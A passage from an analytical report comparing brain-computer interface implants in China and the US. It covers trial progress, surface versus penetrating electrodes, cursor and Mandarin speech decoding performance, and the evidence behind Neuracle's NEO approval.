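| Beinao-1 (NeuCyber, China) | Epidural | More than 44 by October 2026 | Registration trial, application planned for 2027 |
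| NeuroXess (China) | Subdural | 65 cases by October 2026, at most 12 with the full system | Registration trial since July 2026 |
| Neuralink (US) | Penetrating | More than 30 by November 2026 | Pivotal trial cleared in November 2026 |
| Synchron (US) | Inside a blood vessel | No recent count found | Pivotal trial planned for 2026 |
| Precision Neuroscience (US) | Subdural | 70 by November 2026, for short recordings | Research studies |
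| Paradromics (US) | Penetrating | At least 1 long-term participant, June 2026 | Early feasibility study |

The patient numbers in the table are not directly comparable. Precision's 70 patients, mentioned in Nexithon Technologies' account of a brain atlas, provided a little over 180 hours of recordings in total, or under three hours each. These recordings show that surgeons can place the company's sheet in many people, but not how it performs over years. Most of NeuroXess's 65 cases have the same limitation. The figures for Neuralink and Beinao-1 are closer to what patients would want to know, because those implants are meant to stay in.

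Beinao-1 has the most striking growth. Seven people had the device in March 2026. *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (Cheng, 2026) reports that 16 people had it by June, when 16 medical centres were taking part in its studies. By October the total was above 44. If these counts are consistent, more than 37 people received the device in about seven months, whereas the team had planned 36 implantations for the whole year. Neuralink, which is better known and has far more money, grew much more slowly, from 21 participants in January to just over 30 in November.

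Two pairs of companies in the table help separate the effect of country from that of design. StairMed and Neuralink both put electrodes into brain tissue, and StairMed finished enrolling patients in its registration trial two months before Neuralink had permission to begin a pivotal one. NeuroXess and Precision were both founded in 2021 and both use surface sheets, but only NeuroXess has begun a trial that could lead to approval of a long-term implant. Chinese companies seem to reach large trials sooner with either design, though no results from the StairMed or NeuroXess trials are public yet.

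### Did the national plan make NeuroXess fast?

The plan that the seven agencies published in August 2025 can't have helped NeuroXess's early cases much. By then the company had finished its work with both epilepsy patients of 2024. From mid-December 2025 it added about one case a month to its total of 54. At that rate, four or five of the 54 would have come after the plan. NeuroXess has not published the dates, so this is an estimate, but even at five times that rate, most of the 54 would have come before the plan.

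The first full implantation took place twelve weeks after the plan's publication. NeuroXess could not have developed a wireless implant with a chest battery in that time, and Huashan's reviewers needed some of those weeks to examine the device. The plan might have encouraged the hospital to go ahead, though neither partner has said so in its accounts of the operation.

NEO, the commission staff's main evidence for China's strategy, has a similar problem. The NMPA approved the implant only seven months after the plan came out, and Neuracle had been in business since November 2011, according to 虎嗅网's *博睿康冲刺脑机接口第一股，如何让3000万患者用得起才是关键* (2026). Neuracle took more than 14 years to get its first implant approved, so it is a poor example of speed. The plan may have sped up the last few months, when the NMPA was reviewing a device that ministers had just called a national priority.

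Access to hospitals better explains NeuroXess's speed. The company got human data early from epilepsy and tumour patients at Huashan Hospital, whose own committees could approve the research. NeuroXess now claims partnerships with more than 70 research and medical institutions. The state played a large part through a public hospital and a public research institute, but both had existed for decades and neither was created by a BCI policy.

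Rules from before 2025 also helped, because hospital research, special review and the standards for registration trials were already in place when NeuroXess needed them. Every Chinese device company could use them, but most did not move as fast. The rules allowed a firm that already had patients, surgeons and a working device to move quickly.

Local help is harder to judge because little of it is public. Shanghai's BCI plan and Neuro Space both date from 2025, too late to have helped with the first epilepsy cases. City officials could still have helped with the October operation or the trial, which may be what Tao meant when he credited official backing.

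Private investors paid for much of the early work, as far as the public record shows. Without the several hundred million yuan they invested in 2022, NeuroXess might not have survived until the plan. But money does not explain the difference between countries. Neuralink raised $600 million in May 2025, more than NeuroXess has ever raised, but reached its main trial later.

Using a surface sheet made some steps easier for NeuroXess because epilepsy surgeons already use similar ones. The familiar chest surgery probably also helped the company recruit nearly 20 sites, although nobody has tested the company's claim that hundreds of Chinese hospitals could perform the operation safely. StairMed's progress with penetrating electrodes shows that a gentler design is not essential in China, but the gentler design may still have saved NeuroXess months.

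NeuroXess also had other companies to learn from. Neuralink had shown by 2024 that a fully implanted wireless device could work in a person at home. NEO's approval then showed that the NMPA would accept a device that restores some hand function after a neck injury. Less than four months later, NeuroXess began its trial for similar patients, under almost the same official product name. The new naming principles may explain the name, and the company must have chosen its patients before that approval, but a later applicant can avoid many of the arguments that the first applicant had with the regulator.

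Early access to surgical patients looks like the biggest single cause of the speed, though private money and a convenient design also helped. There is a stronger case that the national plan contributed from 2026 onwards. It may have helped to bring in the hospitals, the classification rules and, in October, the state investors. In July 2025 the NMPA had promised to help write a support policy for BCI devices and to communicate better with applicants in special review. If Chinese reviews of implants become faster than those of other new devices, officials can reasonably claim some of the credit.

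### The comparison that would settle it

The clearest comparison would come from following the same implant through both countries' regulatory systems. It would require the dates of the first patient, permission for the main trial, the last enrolment, the application and the decision, and the number of days each regulator spent waiting for the company. Axoft, the American company that tested its implant in Shanghai, could provide a similar comparison if it runs full trials in both countries, but that is years away.

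Researchers could get an answer sooner by comparing devices within China. For every device in special review, they could measure how long each stage took before and after August 2025. If BCIs sped up while other Class III implants, such as new heart valves, did not, the plan would be a plausible cause. If all the devices sped up, the cause would be wider reform at the NMPA. The sample would have to include BCI companies that dropped out or failed, because counting only successes would make any policy look good.

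It would also help to know how much public support each company received. NeuCyber received 200 million yuan from Beijing and has recruited faster than any other company in the table, which fits the idea that direct state funding helps. But it also has 16 centres and an implant that stays outside the dura, and it is impossible to tell from one company which of these factors mattered most.

Some of the missing facts about NeuroXess may come out soon. According to Nexithon Technologies, Chinese outlets said in November that NeuroXess had filed a prospectus to list its shares. Chinese prospectuses normally list government subsidies by year. Large subsidies from 2022 to 2024 would strengthen Tao's account of state help, while subsidies that began only in late 2025 would have come too late to explain most of the work that made the company known.

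## How well surface implants perform against penetrating ones

Starting a large trial early does not show how well an implant works. Paradromics and NeuroXess disagree about how much electrodes on the brain's surface can pick up, but this is not a dispute between countries. China has tested penetrating implants too, and by December 2025 a man with one could steer a wheelchair outdoors, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Scientists Make Breakthrough in Invasive Brain-computer Interface Trial* (2025).

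### What each kind of electrode records

A neuron passes on a signal by producing a voltage pulse, or spike, that lasts about a thousandth of a second. A penetrating electrode has its tip among the neurons, close enough to detect spikes from the nearest ones. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a BrainGate system of this kind. Surgeons placed four small arrays of 1.5-millimetre silicon needles in the brain of a man with ALS. The equipment samples every electrode 30,000 times a second, fast enough to detect the spikes, and the software counts one each time the voltage crosses a set threshold.

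The decoder in this study used the combined activity of neurons near each electrode, although electrodes like these can pick out single neurons. It counted every spike that crossed the threshold, whichever nearby cell had fired, and also used the overall strength of the signal in the frequency range where spikes appear.

A contact on the brain's surface records the combined activity of thousands of cells, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use* (2024). Combining their signals loses information when neighbouring cells do different jobs.

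If half the cells under a surface contact fire when a person tries to move left, and the other half fire when they try to move right, the contact picks up the same rise in activity both times. A penetrating electrode next to one of the "left" cells can tell the two attempts apart. Real cortex is rarely mixed that evenly, and a decoder can compare dozens of contacts at once, so surface implants still recover a good deal of information about the intended movement, though it takes experiments to measure how much.

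### The case for each

The best argument for penetrating electrodes is their record. These electrodes have produced the best results so far in cursor control, handwriting, typing and speech, as Card and colleagues, who work with them, point out. In a BrainGate typing study from March 2026, a paralysed participant reached 110 characters a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, according to Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site. That is about 22 words a minute, counting the usual five characters to a word, and roughly 80 per cent of the speed at which able-bodied people text.

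Tao favors surface implants partly because they avoid damaging tissue. He also says in 郜's Xinmin report that the electrodes should stay more stable over time and that a sheet can reach areas that handle higher language functions. The company believes that sampling many places at once gives AI models richer data, with clearer differences between locations, for learning a general decoder.

Some academics share the worry about tissue. "The brain doesn't like needles being stuck into it," Nick Ramsey, a neuroscientist in Utrecht, told Scientific American. Edward Chang, a surgeon in San Francisco, described a hypothetical array that worked badly after six months and would be risky to replace. Both men have led research with surface electrodes, so they are not neutral, but neither was selling NeuroXess's product.

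Surface implants cover a much larger area than penetrating ones. The man in Card and colleagues' study has 256 electrodes in four arrays, each about three millimetres on a side, which together cover roughly a third of a square centimetre. The Mandarin study by Qian and colleagues, which used NeuroXess hardware, also had 256 electrodes, but spaced three millimetres apart. In a square grid they would cover about 20 square centimetres, more than fifty times as much.

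However, that study gives only modest evidence that covering a wide area of the brain helps. The sheet reached from the motor cortex down over parts of the temporal lobe, but the contacts that helped the decoder most lay over the part of the motor cortex that moves the jaw, lips, tongue and throat. A much smaller sheet in the right place might have done nearly as well. Even the large sheet mostly missed the area that controls the larynx, which sets the pitch of the voice and so matters a lot in Mandarin.

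Wide coverage may be more useful as a safeguard. A tiny array placed slightly off target picks up little useful signal, while a wide sheet probably has some contacts over the right spot. Wide coverage could also help people after a stroke has damaged their speech or movement area, because a decoder would need signals from elsewhere in the brain. Qian and colleagues suggest this as future work. NeuroXess's fully implanted device has only 64 contacts, so it benefits less from wide coverage than the research sheets do.

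### What bits per second measures

Cursor speeds are the most quoted numbers in this debate. The usual test shows a grid of squares, lights one up, and asks the user to select it. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, score it with this formula:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

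N is the number of squares. Each correct selection conveys more bits as N grows. The usual reason for subtracting one from N is that a real keyboard needs a delete key. Each wrong selection cancels a right one, because the user would need another selection to fix it. In an example from Pandarinath and colleagues, a net rate of one correct selection per second on an eight-square grid comes to 2.8 bits per second.

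At 5.2 bits per second, the NeuroXess patient would make about 61 net correct selections a minute on a six-by-six grid, where each selection is worth log₂(35), or 5.13 bits. On a 30-by-30 grid, where each is worth 9.81 bits, he would make about 32. Xu wrote that the speed allows dozens of characters or commands a minute, which is consistent with either grid.

A person's score also depends on the size of the grid. One participant in Pandarinath and colleagues' study, a 63-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, averaged 3.7 bits per second on a six-by-six grid and 4.16 on a nine-by-nine one. By the formula, his net selections fell from about 43 a minute to 39, but each carried more bits.

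In Card and colleagues' study, even which device was faster depended on the grid. On a 14-by-14 grid, the participant scored 2.90 bits per second with his implant and 0.80 with an eye-tracker. On a six-by-six grid with larger squares, he scored 1.67 with the implant and 2.59 with the eye-tracker. A company could choose the first grid and report that its implant was more than three times as fast as eye-tracking, even though the implant was slower on the second.

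An older measure, the information transfer rate, uses the same unit but penalizes errors less. A user who gets half the selections wrong on a 36-square grid scores zero by the formula above, because the errors cancel the correct selections. Under the most common version of the older measure, the same user scores about 1.6 bits per selection. Pandarinath and colleagues prefer the stricter measure because it is closer to what a person can actually communicate.

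Even the strict score measures peak performance. Pandarinath and colleagues recalibrated before each set of tests, and they state that they designed their protocol to find a participant's top speed, leaving stability for other work.

### Comparing 5.2 with 10

Tom's Hardware repeats the Financial Times' figure of 10 bits per second for Neuralink but does not give the task, the amount of practice or the number of users behind it. NeuroXess's performance is only a little better documented, since Qian mentions standard tests but not the grid or the formula.

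If both companies used a 900-square grid and the strict formula, the Neuralink user made about 61 net selections a minute and the NeuroXess patient 32. If NeuroXess used 36 squares and Neuralink 900, both users made about 61. In the second case, the Neuralink user's task would still have been harder because the squares were smaller, but "twice as fast" would not mean twice as many clicks.

The users may also have had different amounts of practice. The NeuroXess patient had had his implant for only about six weeks when the company announced his score. By February 2026, Neuralink's first user had had his for two years, and the 10 in the report could have come from someone with that much experience.

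The number of users probably matters more. NeuroXess tested one person, while Neuralink had 21 in its trial. Pandarinath and colleagues tested three people with similar penetrating arrays on the same six-by-six grid, and their average rates were 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. The fastest user was more than two and a half times as quick as the slowest, a wider gap than between 5.2 and 10. He also had the least experience, about a month compared with a year and a half for the others. If Neuralink reported its best user out of 21, that person would probably beat a rival's only user even if the two implants were equally good.

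The NeuroXess score looks better when compared with published results. In 2017 Pandarinath and colleagues believed that 4.16 was the highest rate documented for a person with a motor impairment using a BCI, and that result came from penetrating electrodes in the hand area. The 2026 result of 2.90 also came from penetrating electrodes, though surgeons had placed those for speech. If NeuroXess used a normal grid and the strict formula, its 64-contact surface sheet would have beaten both, which would be evidence against the view that surface signals are too coarse for good cursor control.

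Neuralink is probably still faster, because a twofold difference is a lot to attribute to grids and luck, and its implant has about 16 times as many channels. But the difference in channels also makes it hard to attribute the gap to the position of the electrodes. A surface sheet with 1,000 contacts might close much of the gap, but we can't tell from comparing these two products.

The reported delay between intention and movement does not distinguish the two designs either. StairMed, which uses penetrating electrodes, and NeuroXess both give a figure of less than 50 milliseconds (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work*).

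### Training the decoder, then training it again

Some of the difference in performance between two implants comes from software. Training adjusts a neural network until its output matches the movements or sentences that researchers asked the user to attempt.

With good signals this can be quick. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024), an earlier paper on the man in Card and colleagues' study, reports that half an hour of attempted speech was enough for 99.6 per cent accuracy on a 50-word vocabulary. The next day the researchers expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and after another 1.4 hours of examples the system got 90.2 per cent of words right. With more data, its accuracy later held at 97.5 per cent.

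Decoding Mandarin from the brain's surface took more training data. Qian and colleagues' decoder identified 20.4 per cent of syllables after training on five readings of each, 55.6 per cent after twenty, and 71.2 per cent after training on the full set, in which their volunteer read each syllable at least 30 times. She supplied about nine hours of data in all. The two tasks are too different for a fair comparison of electrodes, partly because this decoder had to identify each syllable without context from the syllables around it.

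Brain signals also drift. An electrode may shift slightly, or the user may be tired or imagine a movement differently, and a decoder that worked well one day can do worse a few days later. The traditional remedy is to stop and recalibrate, which is inconvenient to do every day.

Card and colleagues' system did most of this calibration in the background. Their participant rated each sentence after it was decoded, and the system trained on the ones he marked correct. It kept an updated decoder only if the update did better on sentences held back for testing. He needed between zero and 20 prompted sentences at the start of a day. Replacing a simple linear decoder with a small neural network cut the average wait for cursor control from two minutes to less than one, and total daily cursor calibration from about 17 minutes to nine.

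Signals from surface implants may drift less than those from penetrating ones. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI* describes a participant with a surface implant who gave a computer six spoken commands. The decoder recognised about 91 per cent of them over three months without retraining. Telling six commands apart is far easier than recognising any word in a language, so the test could have missed a fair amount of drift. Still, this is close to what someone who wants a few reliable commands needs. NeuroXess does not seem to have published how often patients with its fully implanted devices have to recalibrate them.

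Starting from a decoder already trained on other people's brain recordings would save more time. Qian and colleagues propose building one model from many participants' data, matching their electrode positions on a standard map of the brain, and then adjusting the model for each new user. NeuroXess's wide sheets might help with this if they record similar regions in everyone.

The company is collecting data for something like this. At its SimLife test site, it records about 18,000 hours of neural activity a year to train models of what users intend, according to Nexithon Technologies. A year has only 8,760 hours, so the recordings must come from several people. Spread across 12 patients, the most who could have had the full system by late October, the total comes to about four hours a day each, which is possible but twice what the first patient was doing in December 2025. The man in Card and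 colleagues' study used his implant for 3,800 hours over nearly two years. Sergey Stavisky, who helped lead that work, called the result by far the largest single-neuron recording from one person, in Dolan (2026), *Unprecedented brain implant allows paralyzed man to completely control his computer*.

### What a language model adds to speech decoding

Speech systems have two stages. A neural network turns brain activity into probabilities for small units of sound. A language model, which has learned from text how words tend to follow one another, then finds a likely sentence that fits those sounds.

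English systems usually decode phonemes, the sounds that make up words. Card and colleagues' decoder estimates the probabilities of 39 phonemes every 80 milliseconds. A language model assembles candidate sentences as the user tries to speak, and when he finishes, a larger model of the kind used in chatbots ranks them again. After the team's final upgrade, settling on a sentence took a median of 1.8 seconds, of which the language models took 1.6.

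This stage is harder in Mandarin, where around 3,500 common characters share about 418 basic syllables, or 1,298 if the four tones count separately. Qian and colleagues give the example of *jiā*, which can stand for more than 20 characters, including those for "family", "plus" and "good". Even if the sound were decoded perfectly, the language model would still have to choose the character. And because a Chinese syllable contains so few sounds, a single mistake often produces another real syllable, which makes the error harder to notice. Qian and colleagues therefore decode whole syllables and tones, whereas an English system would decode phonemes.

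The language model can also hide a decoder's errors by turning what would have been gibberish into a fluent sentence that the user never meant. One example from Card and colleagues is "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". Their participant rated it as mostly correct, but a listener would have no easy way to tell which word was wrong.

A good language model can make up for poor signals, so two systems with the same word accuracy may be getting very different amounts of information from the brain. To make electrodes easier to compare, researchers should report accuracy with and without the language model, as Qian and colleagues do.

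### Mandarin from the surface

Their study is the main published evidence of how well a NeuroXess sheet can decode speech. The volunteer, who was awaiting epilepsy surgery, could speak normally. She read single characters aloud, three times each, from a set that covered 394 syllables. The decoder used one second of brain activity around the start of each syllable and identified the syllable correctly 71.2 per cent of the time, against about 0.25 per cent by chance. It identified the tone correctly 69.1 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, even though the sheet mostly missed the brain area that controls the larynx.

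On her last day she read whole sentences while the system decoded them live. It got 61.5 per cent of characters right from brain signals alone and 73.1 per cent with the language model, at 49.7 characters a minute. The test used only five sentences, which she read six times. The percentages fit a set of 26 characters, which would mean the language model raised the typical score from 16 right to 19. That is too few characters to be confident about the result, and the reported range for the higher figure is 61.5 to 80.8 per cent.

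The speed partly reflects the deliberate pause she left after reading each character. The system might or might not have made more mistakes with a faster reader.

One larger reason for caution is that on the final day the software used a microphone to detect when the patient began each syllable. A microphone would pick up little or nothing from a person who cannot speak. The team later built a detector that uses brain activity instead and adds about a fifth of a second of delay. They tested it on recordings from her and another epilepsy patient, and found that it also worked when people mouthed words silently.

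Some of the contacts also lay over areas that respond to sound, and according to the paper, part of the activity there may have come from her hearing her own voice. A mute patient would not produce that signal. It probably contributed little to the result, because the most important contacts were over the mouth area, but measuring its contribution would require a trial in people who have lost their speech.

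The researchers then had her use decoded speech to control a robotic arm, which carried out 54 per cent of her commands correctly, although each was only one to three characters long. She also spoke through a digital avatar and asked a chatbot questions, with 76.9 and 65.4 per cent of characters decoded correctly, respectively. The paper is a strong demonstration that a surface sheet can tell hundreds of Mandarin syllables apart, but a system that gets about one character in four wrong is not yet good enough for conversation.

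### Speech from inside the tissue

The strongest results come from Casey Harrell, the man in Card and colleagues' study. He got his implant in 2023, when he was 45 and ALS had made his speech very hard to understand. Before that, he communicated at about six or seven words a minute, using a head-controlled mouse or someone who could interpret his sounds. With the implant, he averaged 56 words a minute. Over 19 months at home, he produced 183,060 sentences, kept a full-time job, and used the system on most days without a researcher present.

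The result is remarkable, but the participant did not reach more than 99 per cent accuracy and 56 words a minute at the same time. The headline accuracy comes from tests in which he repeated sentences from a screen, trying to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which tired him less, he managed about 50 words a minute with 96.5 per cent accuracy. In his own conversations, where nobody else knew what he meant to say, he rated 53 per cent of sentences as correct straight away, corrected another 13 per cent himself and called a further 26 per cent mostly correct.

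The evidence also comes from only one man, who still has some ability to move his mouth. His system uses cables through the skin of his head and a cart of computers in his home, so it avoids the compromises that a small wireless implant requires. Dolan notes that several of the researchers hold patents on speech decoding.

A Chinese trial has now removed the cables by using two wireless StairMed implants, each with 256 channels. A woman with ALS received them at Huashan Hospital in September 2026. 人民網日本語版's *中国初の中国語の2標的型BMIの臨床試験に成功* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily online, identifies her as Li, aged 53. According to Faisal (2026), in *China's First Wireless Mandarin Brain Implant Lets an ALS Patient Speak Again*, one implant picks up the movements of speech and the other picks up the control of tone. The second implant addresses the gap in Qian and colleagues' coverage.

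After more than a month of practice, Li produced about 80 characters a minute when she tried to speak, with over 95 per cent correct, and about 110 when she mouthed silently, with over 90 per cent correct. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports these figures and says the test placed no limit on vocabulary. The team announced the figures at a briefing and has not published a paper, so they deserve less weight than those from the other two studies. But they are easier to believe because, like Harrell's, they show faster and less accurate output when silent.

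| | Qian and colleagues | StairMed trial (Inside BCI) | Card and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 256, surface | Two implants of 256 channels, penetrating | 256, penetrating |
| User | Woman with epilepsy who could speak | Woman with ALS | Man with ALS |
| Time with the implant | 13 days | About two months | Nearly two years |
| Test material | Five fixed sentences | Open vocabulary | 125,000-word vocabulary |
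| Accuracy | 73.1% of characters | Over 95% | Over 99% of words in prompted tests |
| Speed | 49.7 characters a minute | About 80 characters a minute | 31 words a minute in those tests, 56 in daily use |

Speeds in Chinese characters and English words cannot be compared directly, but each can be expressed as a percentage of normal speaking speed, which is about 220 characters a minute in Mandarin and 150 words a minute in English. By that measure, Qian and colleagues' volunteer reached 23 per cent, StairMed's patient 36 per cent when she tried to speak aloud, and Harrell 37 per cent in daily use.

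The penetrating systems did better on every performance measure in the table. They also had more time and, in StairMed's case, twice as many channels. Qian and colleagues had to finish within two weeks because their volunteer was in hospital for another reason, while the team working with Harrell could spend that long just waiting for his wounds to heal.

Some older results allow a fairer comparison. In August 2023 two American groups introduced speech implants for women who could no longer speak intelligibly. Chang's used a surface sheet and BrainGate's used penetrating arrays, and both got about one word in four wrong. The penetrating system's task was harder because its vocabulary was 125,000 words, against a possible 30,000 for the surface system. A year later, with twice as many electrodes and better software, BrainGate had cut its error rate to under 3 per cent for Harrell. No surface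 system in these accounts has improved as much. That may be because the surface signal is poorer, or because nobody has yet given a large surface sheet to a mute patient and spent two years improving the decoder.

### Tao's 300 words a minute

Xu reports Tao as saying that BCIs combined with AI could eventually let patients communicate at about 300 words a minute, twice the speed of natural speech. At one and a half to two characters per Mandarin word, that is at least 450 characters a minute, nine times the rate that Qian and colleagues in Tao's group measured.

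The Slop's *chinas ai brain implants are leaving the lab* has since reported Tao's claim that NeuroXess's language model achieved a similar number, decoding Mandarin at 300 characters a minute from a 35-year-old woman with epilepsy. Lara Translate's *China moves AI brain implants from trials towards real-world use*, a machine summary of an article in Nature, repeats the speed. The figure counts characters rather than words, so even if the claim is right, it gets at most two-thirds of the way to the forecast. Neither account gives the accuracy or vocabulary size. The figure may also describe how fast the software can process brain data rather than how fast the woman could say something new.

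One reason to doubt the forecast itself is that today's speech decoders follow the user's attempts to move the mouth, so they cannot produce words faster than the person tries to say them. Harrell sped up when he stopped using his voice, but he was still mouthing every word. To reach 300 words a minute, a patient would have to attempt speech at twice the normal rate, or the AI would have to supply words the patient had not yet attempted. Such predictive text could be very useful, but the user would have to check the suggestions, and the speed would depend more on the language model than on the implant.

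### A test that would settle it

A fair comparison of cursor control would give each kind of implant to several people with similar neck injuries, placed at the hand area of the motor cortex. They would practise for the same number of hours, then take the same test on a small grid and a large one, scored by the strict formula, with no word prediction. The companies would publish every user's result. Researchers could then rerun both decoders using only 64 channels from each person. If the penetrating implants still performed better, the likely reason would be the position of their electrodes. If they didn't, NeuroXess would mainly need a larger sheet with more electrodes.

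A speech test would be more informative, because speech puts heavier demands on the signal, and Huashan Hospital could run much of it. Its surgeons have implanted both NeuroXess's sheets and StairMed's arrays, and NeuroXess is preparing a registration trial for speech there. Both groups of patients could attempt the same few hundred Mandarin sentences, none of them used in training, after the same number of hours. An outside team would score the results twice, once using the same language model for both groups and once using none. The patients would have to be unable to make themselves understood, and the decoder would have to work without a microphone.

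If the surface group came within a few points of StairMed's 95 per cent, penetrating electrodes would be hard to justify for most patients. If it stayed near 73 per cent after months of practice, Paradromics would be right about speech, and NeuroXess would have to argue that many people would still choose a safer, slower device.

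## The first approved implant: evidence, price and insurance

Neuracle's NEO has fewer contacts than any other implant described so far, and it is the only one hospitals can sell to patients. The NMPA approved it on 13 March 2026, and surgeons at Huashan Hospital performed the first commercial implantation on 13 July. NeuroXess is testing a different device in similar patients, so NEO is the best available guide to how much evidence the regulator will want from NeuroXess and who might pay for its implant.

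### Eight contacts and an air-powered glove

Neuracle developed NEO with Tsinghua University. In the developers' account of the first patient's operation, surgeons opened a round window in his skull, stitched two strips of electrodes to the dura and put the bone back. They set a coin-sized titanium unit into a groove three or four millimetres deep in the outside of the skull. One strip lay over the motor cortex and the other over the neighbouring area that handles touch. The team had chosen where to place the strips using brain scans taken while the man imagined grasping and while an experimenter moved his hand.

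The implant has no battery. A magnet holds a coil against the scalp, the coil powers the implant through the skin, and the implant sends its recordings out by radio. This avoids both the heat of a battery charging in the head and the chest surgery that NeuroXess's patients need, but the wearer has to keep the coil in place while using the device.

NEO's software only has to distinguish an imagined grasp from rest, which is easier than decoding cursor movements. When the wearer imagines closing the hand, slow brain rhythms under the contacts weaken and activity above about 50 cycles a second grows stronger. The software detects the change, and air pressure closes a glove around the object. When the wearer stops imagining, the glove opens. The first patient needed ten minutes of calibration, and the decoder recognised a grasp about 1.2 seconds after a cue on the screen.

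Eating interfered with decoding because the jaw muscles produce electrical noise. With two older decoding methods, the first patient's chewing set off false grasps every time. The team's own method cut the rate to 20 per cent, though the patient could still drop a fork.

Published counts of NEO's channels range from 8 to 256. Platt gives eight, which is right because each of the two strips has four contacts. *World's First BCI Device Registration Approved* (Gong, 2026) mentions two electrodes, presumably meaning the strips. Paradromics' figure of 256 is implausible. NEO's contacts are 3.2 millimetres wide and 8 millimetres apart, so 256 of them would cover about 160 square centimetres and require a very large opening in the skull. Paradromics may have confused NEO with a research sheet like NeuroXess's.

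Whether NEO was the world's first approved invasive BCI depends on the definition of a BCI. *Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China* (Chen, Qing and colleagues, 2026) lists five BCI-related products with NMPA approval by June 2026, none of them from NeuroXess. Three are EEG systems for rehabilitation. The other two are NEO and a deep brain stimulator from Rishena, approved in 2025 for Parkinson's disease. The stimulator records signals inside the brain and adjusts its pulses in response, so Chen and colleagues classify it as a BCI under the definition that the NMPA published in June. NEO has a stronger claim to be the first approved implant that lets a paralysed person operate something outside the body.

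### Who may receive it

The approval covers people aged 18 to 60 with a spinal cord injury between the second and sixth neck segments, according to CGTN's summary of the NMPA notice. They must have been diagnosed over a year ago and been stable for at least six months after standard treatment. They must be unable to grasp but still have some use of the upper arm. 虎嗅网's *全球首例！中国脑机接口落地，370万名脊髓损伤患者迎来新希望* (2026) gives an upper age of 65 as an enrolment condition, so that figure may come from the trial.

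The injury must also be graded A to C on a standard five-grade scale. Grade A means no feeling or movement in the lowest segments of the spinal cord. Grade B means some feeling but no movement below the injury. Grade C means some movement below the injury, but most muscles there are too weak to lift a limb against gravity.

The rule about the upper arm makes sense because NEO works through a glove, and closing the hand is little use to someone who cannot reach an object. But it excludes many of the most severely paralysed people, probably including NeuroXess's first patient, who was paralysed below the shoulders.

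China has more than 3.7 million people with spinal cord injuries, but 虎嗅网 warns against treating that number as NEO's market. Besides meeting the official conditions, a patient needs a working motor cortex and good cognition, and must train six hours a day for more than a month. Hospitals need rehabilitation staff to supervise the training and keep adjusting the software.

### What the trial measured

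Neuracle tested NEO in 36 people. Four were in an early feasibility study that began at Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing in October 2023, and the other 32 were in the registration trial at 11 hospitals. Pandaily's *100% Success Rate* (2025) reports that the registration trial began in May 2025, with Mao Ying of Huashan and Zhao Guoguang of Xuanwu as lead investigators. According to Fudan University's *全球首款国产植入式脑机接口获批上市* (2026), Mao said that the 32 had lost the use of their hands to high neck injuries and that their rehabilitation had plateaued for three to four years.

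The investigators measured grasping with the Action Research Arm Test (ARAT), in which the participant picks up and moves blocks, balls and other objects. An examiner scores each task from 0 to 3. The full test has 19 tasks, so the maximum score for one arm is 57.

Three months after surgery, all 32 participants met the trial's target for grasping with the device's help, 虎嗅网 reports. Without the device, 22 of them (68.8 per cent) scored at least six points higher than before surgery. Stroke researchers commonly treat a gain of about six points as the smallest that matters to a patient. Pandaily reports an average gain of eight to nine points in grasping, and of 10.71 points in overall arm function without the device.

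The perfect score for assisted grasping mainly shows that the decoder triggered the air-powered glove reliably, since such a glove should help almost anyone who cannot close their own hand. It does not show whether a brain signal is a better trigger than a button or a spoken command.

The improvement with bare hands matters more, because it suggests that some patients recovered movement of their own. But the trial seems to have had no control group, and the investigators compared each patient's score only with an earlier one. The patients' long plateau under ordinary rehabilitation makes a spontaneous recovery unlikely, but they may have improved because they had started practicing six hours a day. To separate the effect of the implant from that of the practice, the investigators would have needed similar patients who trained just as hard with a glove that closed at the push of a button.

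The first patient's results raise the same doubt. He was a man in his fifties with a complete injury at the fourth neck segment, and his combined ARAT score for both hands rose by 27 points over nine months of home use. The right hand, which wore the glove, gained 16 points, and the left gained 11 without it. The developers think that imagining a grasp while feeling the hand close may strengthen surviving connections in the spinal cord, and this recovery could conceivably spread to the other side. Practice at the test or a more active life could also have raised the left hand's score.

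The patient's results are good evidence that the implant gives a better signal than a scalp EEG cap. On a scale that penalises both missed grasps and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, his implant scored 0.90 and scalp EEG scored 0.16, only a little above chance. He moved an object to a marked square within ten seconds every time with the glove and 35 per cent of the time without it.

Another early participant, Dong, received his implant in November 2024 after a car accident damaged his spinal cord. Before the operation, he could move his arms slightly but not use his fingers. Eleven months after it, he wrote his name, according to MIT Technology Review's *China has approved the world's first invasive brain-computer chip* (2026). Fudan University's article adds that he did this without the device, steadying his right hand with his left. It also says this took him two years, which cannot be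 right because the article came out only 16 months after his operation.

Outsiders know much less about the other participants. MIT Technology Review found that the developers had published details of only one early case, in a preprint, and Neuracle did not answer the magazine's questions. Chen and colleagues searched the main Chinese trial registry up to the end of June 2026 and found no trials of implants that sit on or above the brain's surface. Without a registered plan, outsiders can't easily check whether the investigators reported the outcomes they originally chose. The NMPA will have seen far more data than the public has.

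### Follow-up and safety

By early December 2025 the 32 patients had lived with their implants for a combined 4,951 days, an average of about 155 each. Pandaily reports no device faults or device-related harm over that period. This is encouraging for an operation on the head, but with only 32 patients, the true rate of such problems could still be as high as about 9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The count includes only problems that doctors attributed to the device, so it may omit surgical complications.

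Paradromics writes that the 36 patients had 18 months of follow-up. The main trial began ten months before the approval, so none of its 32 participants could have reached 18 months. Neither could Dong, who had his operation 16 months before the approval. At most three patients could have been followed for that long. If all 32 participants in the main trial kept their implants, their average follow-up was about eight months when the NMPA made its decision.

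### A fee, a code and a filing

Chinese officials dealt separately with the fee for BCI surgery, the code for the device and the insurance that pays part of the bill. News reports often mix up the three.

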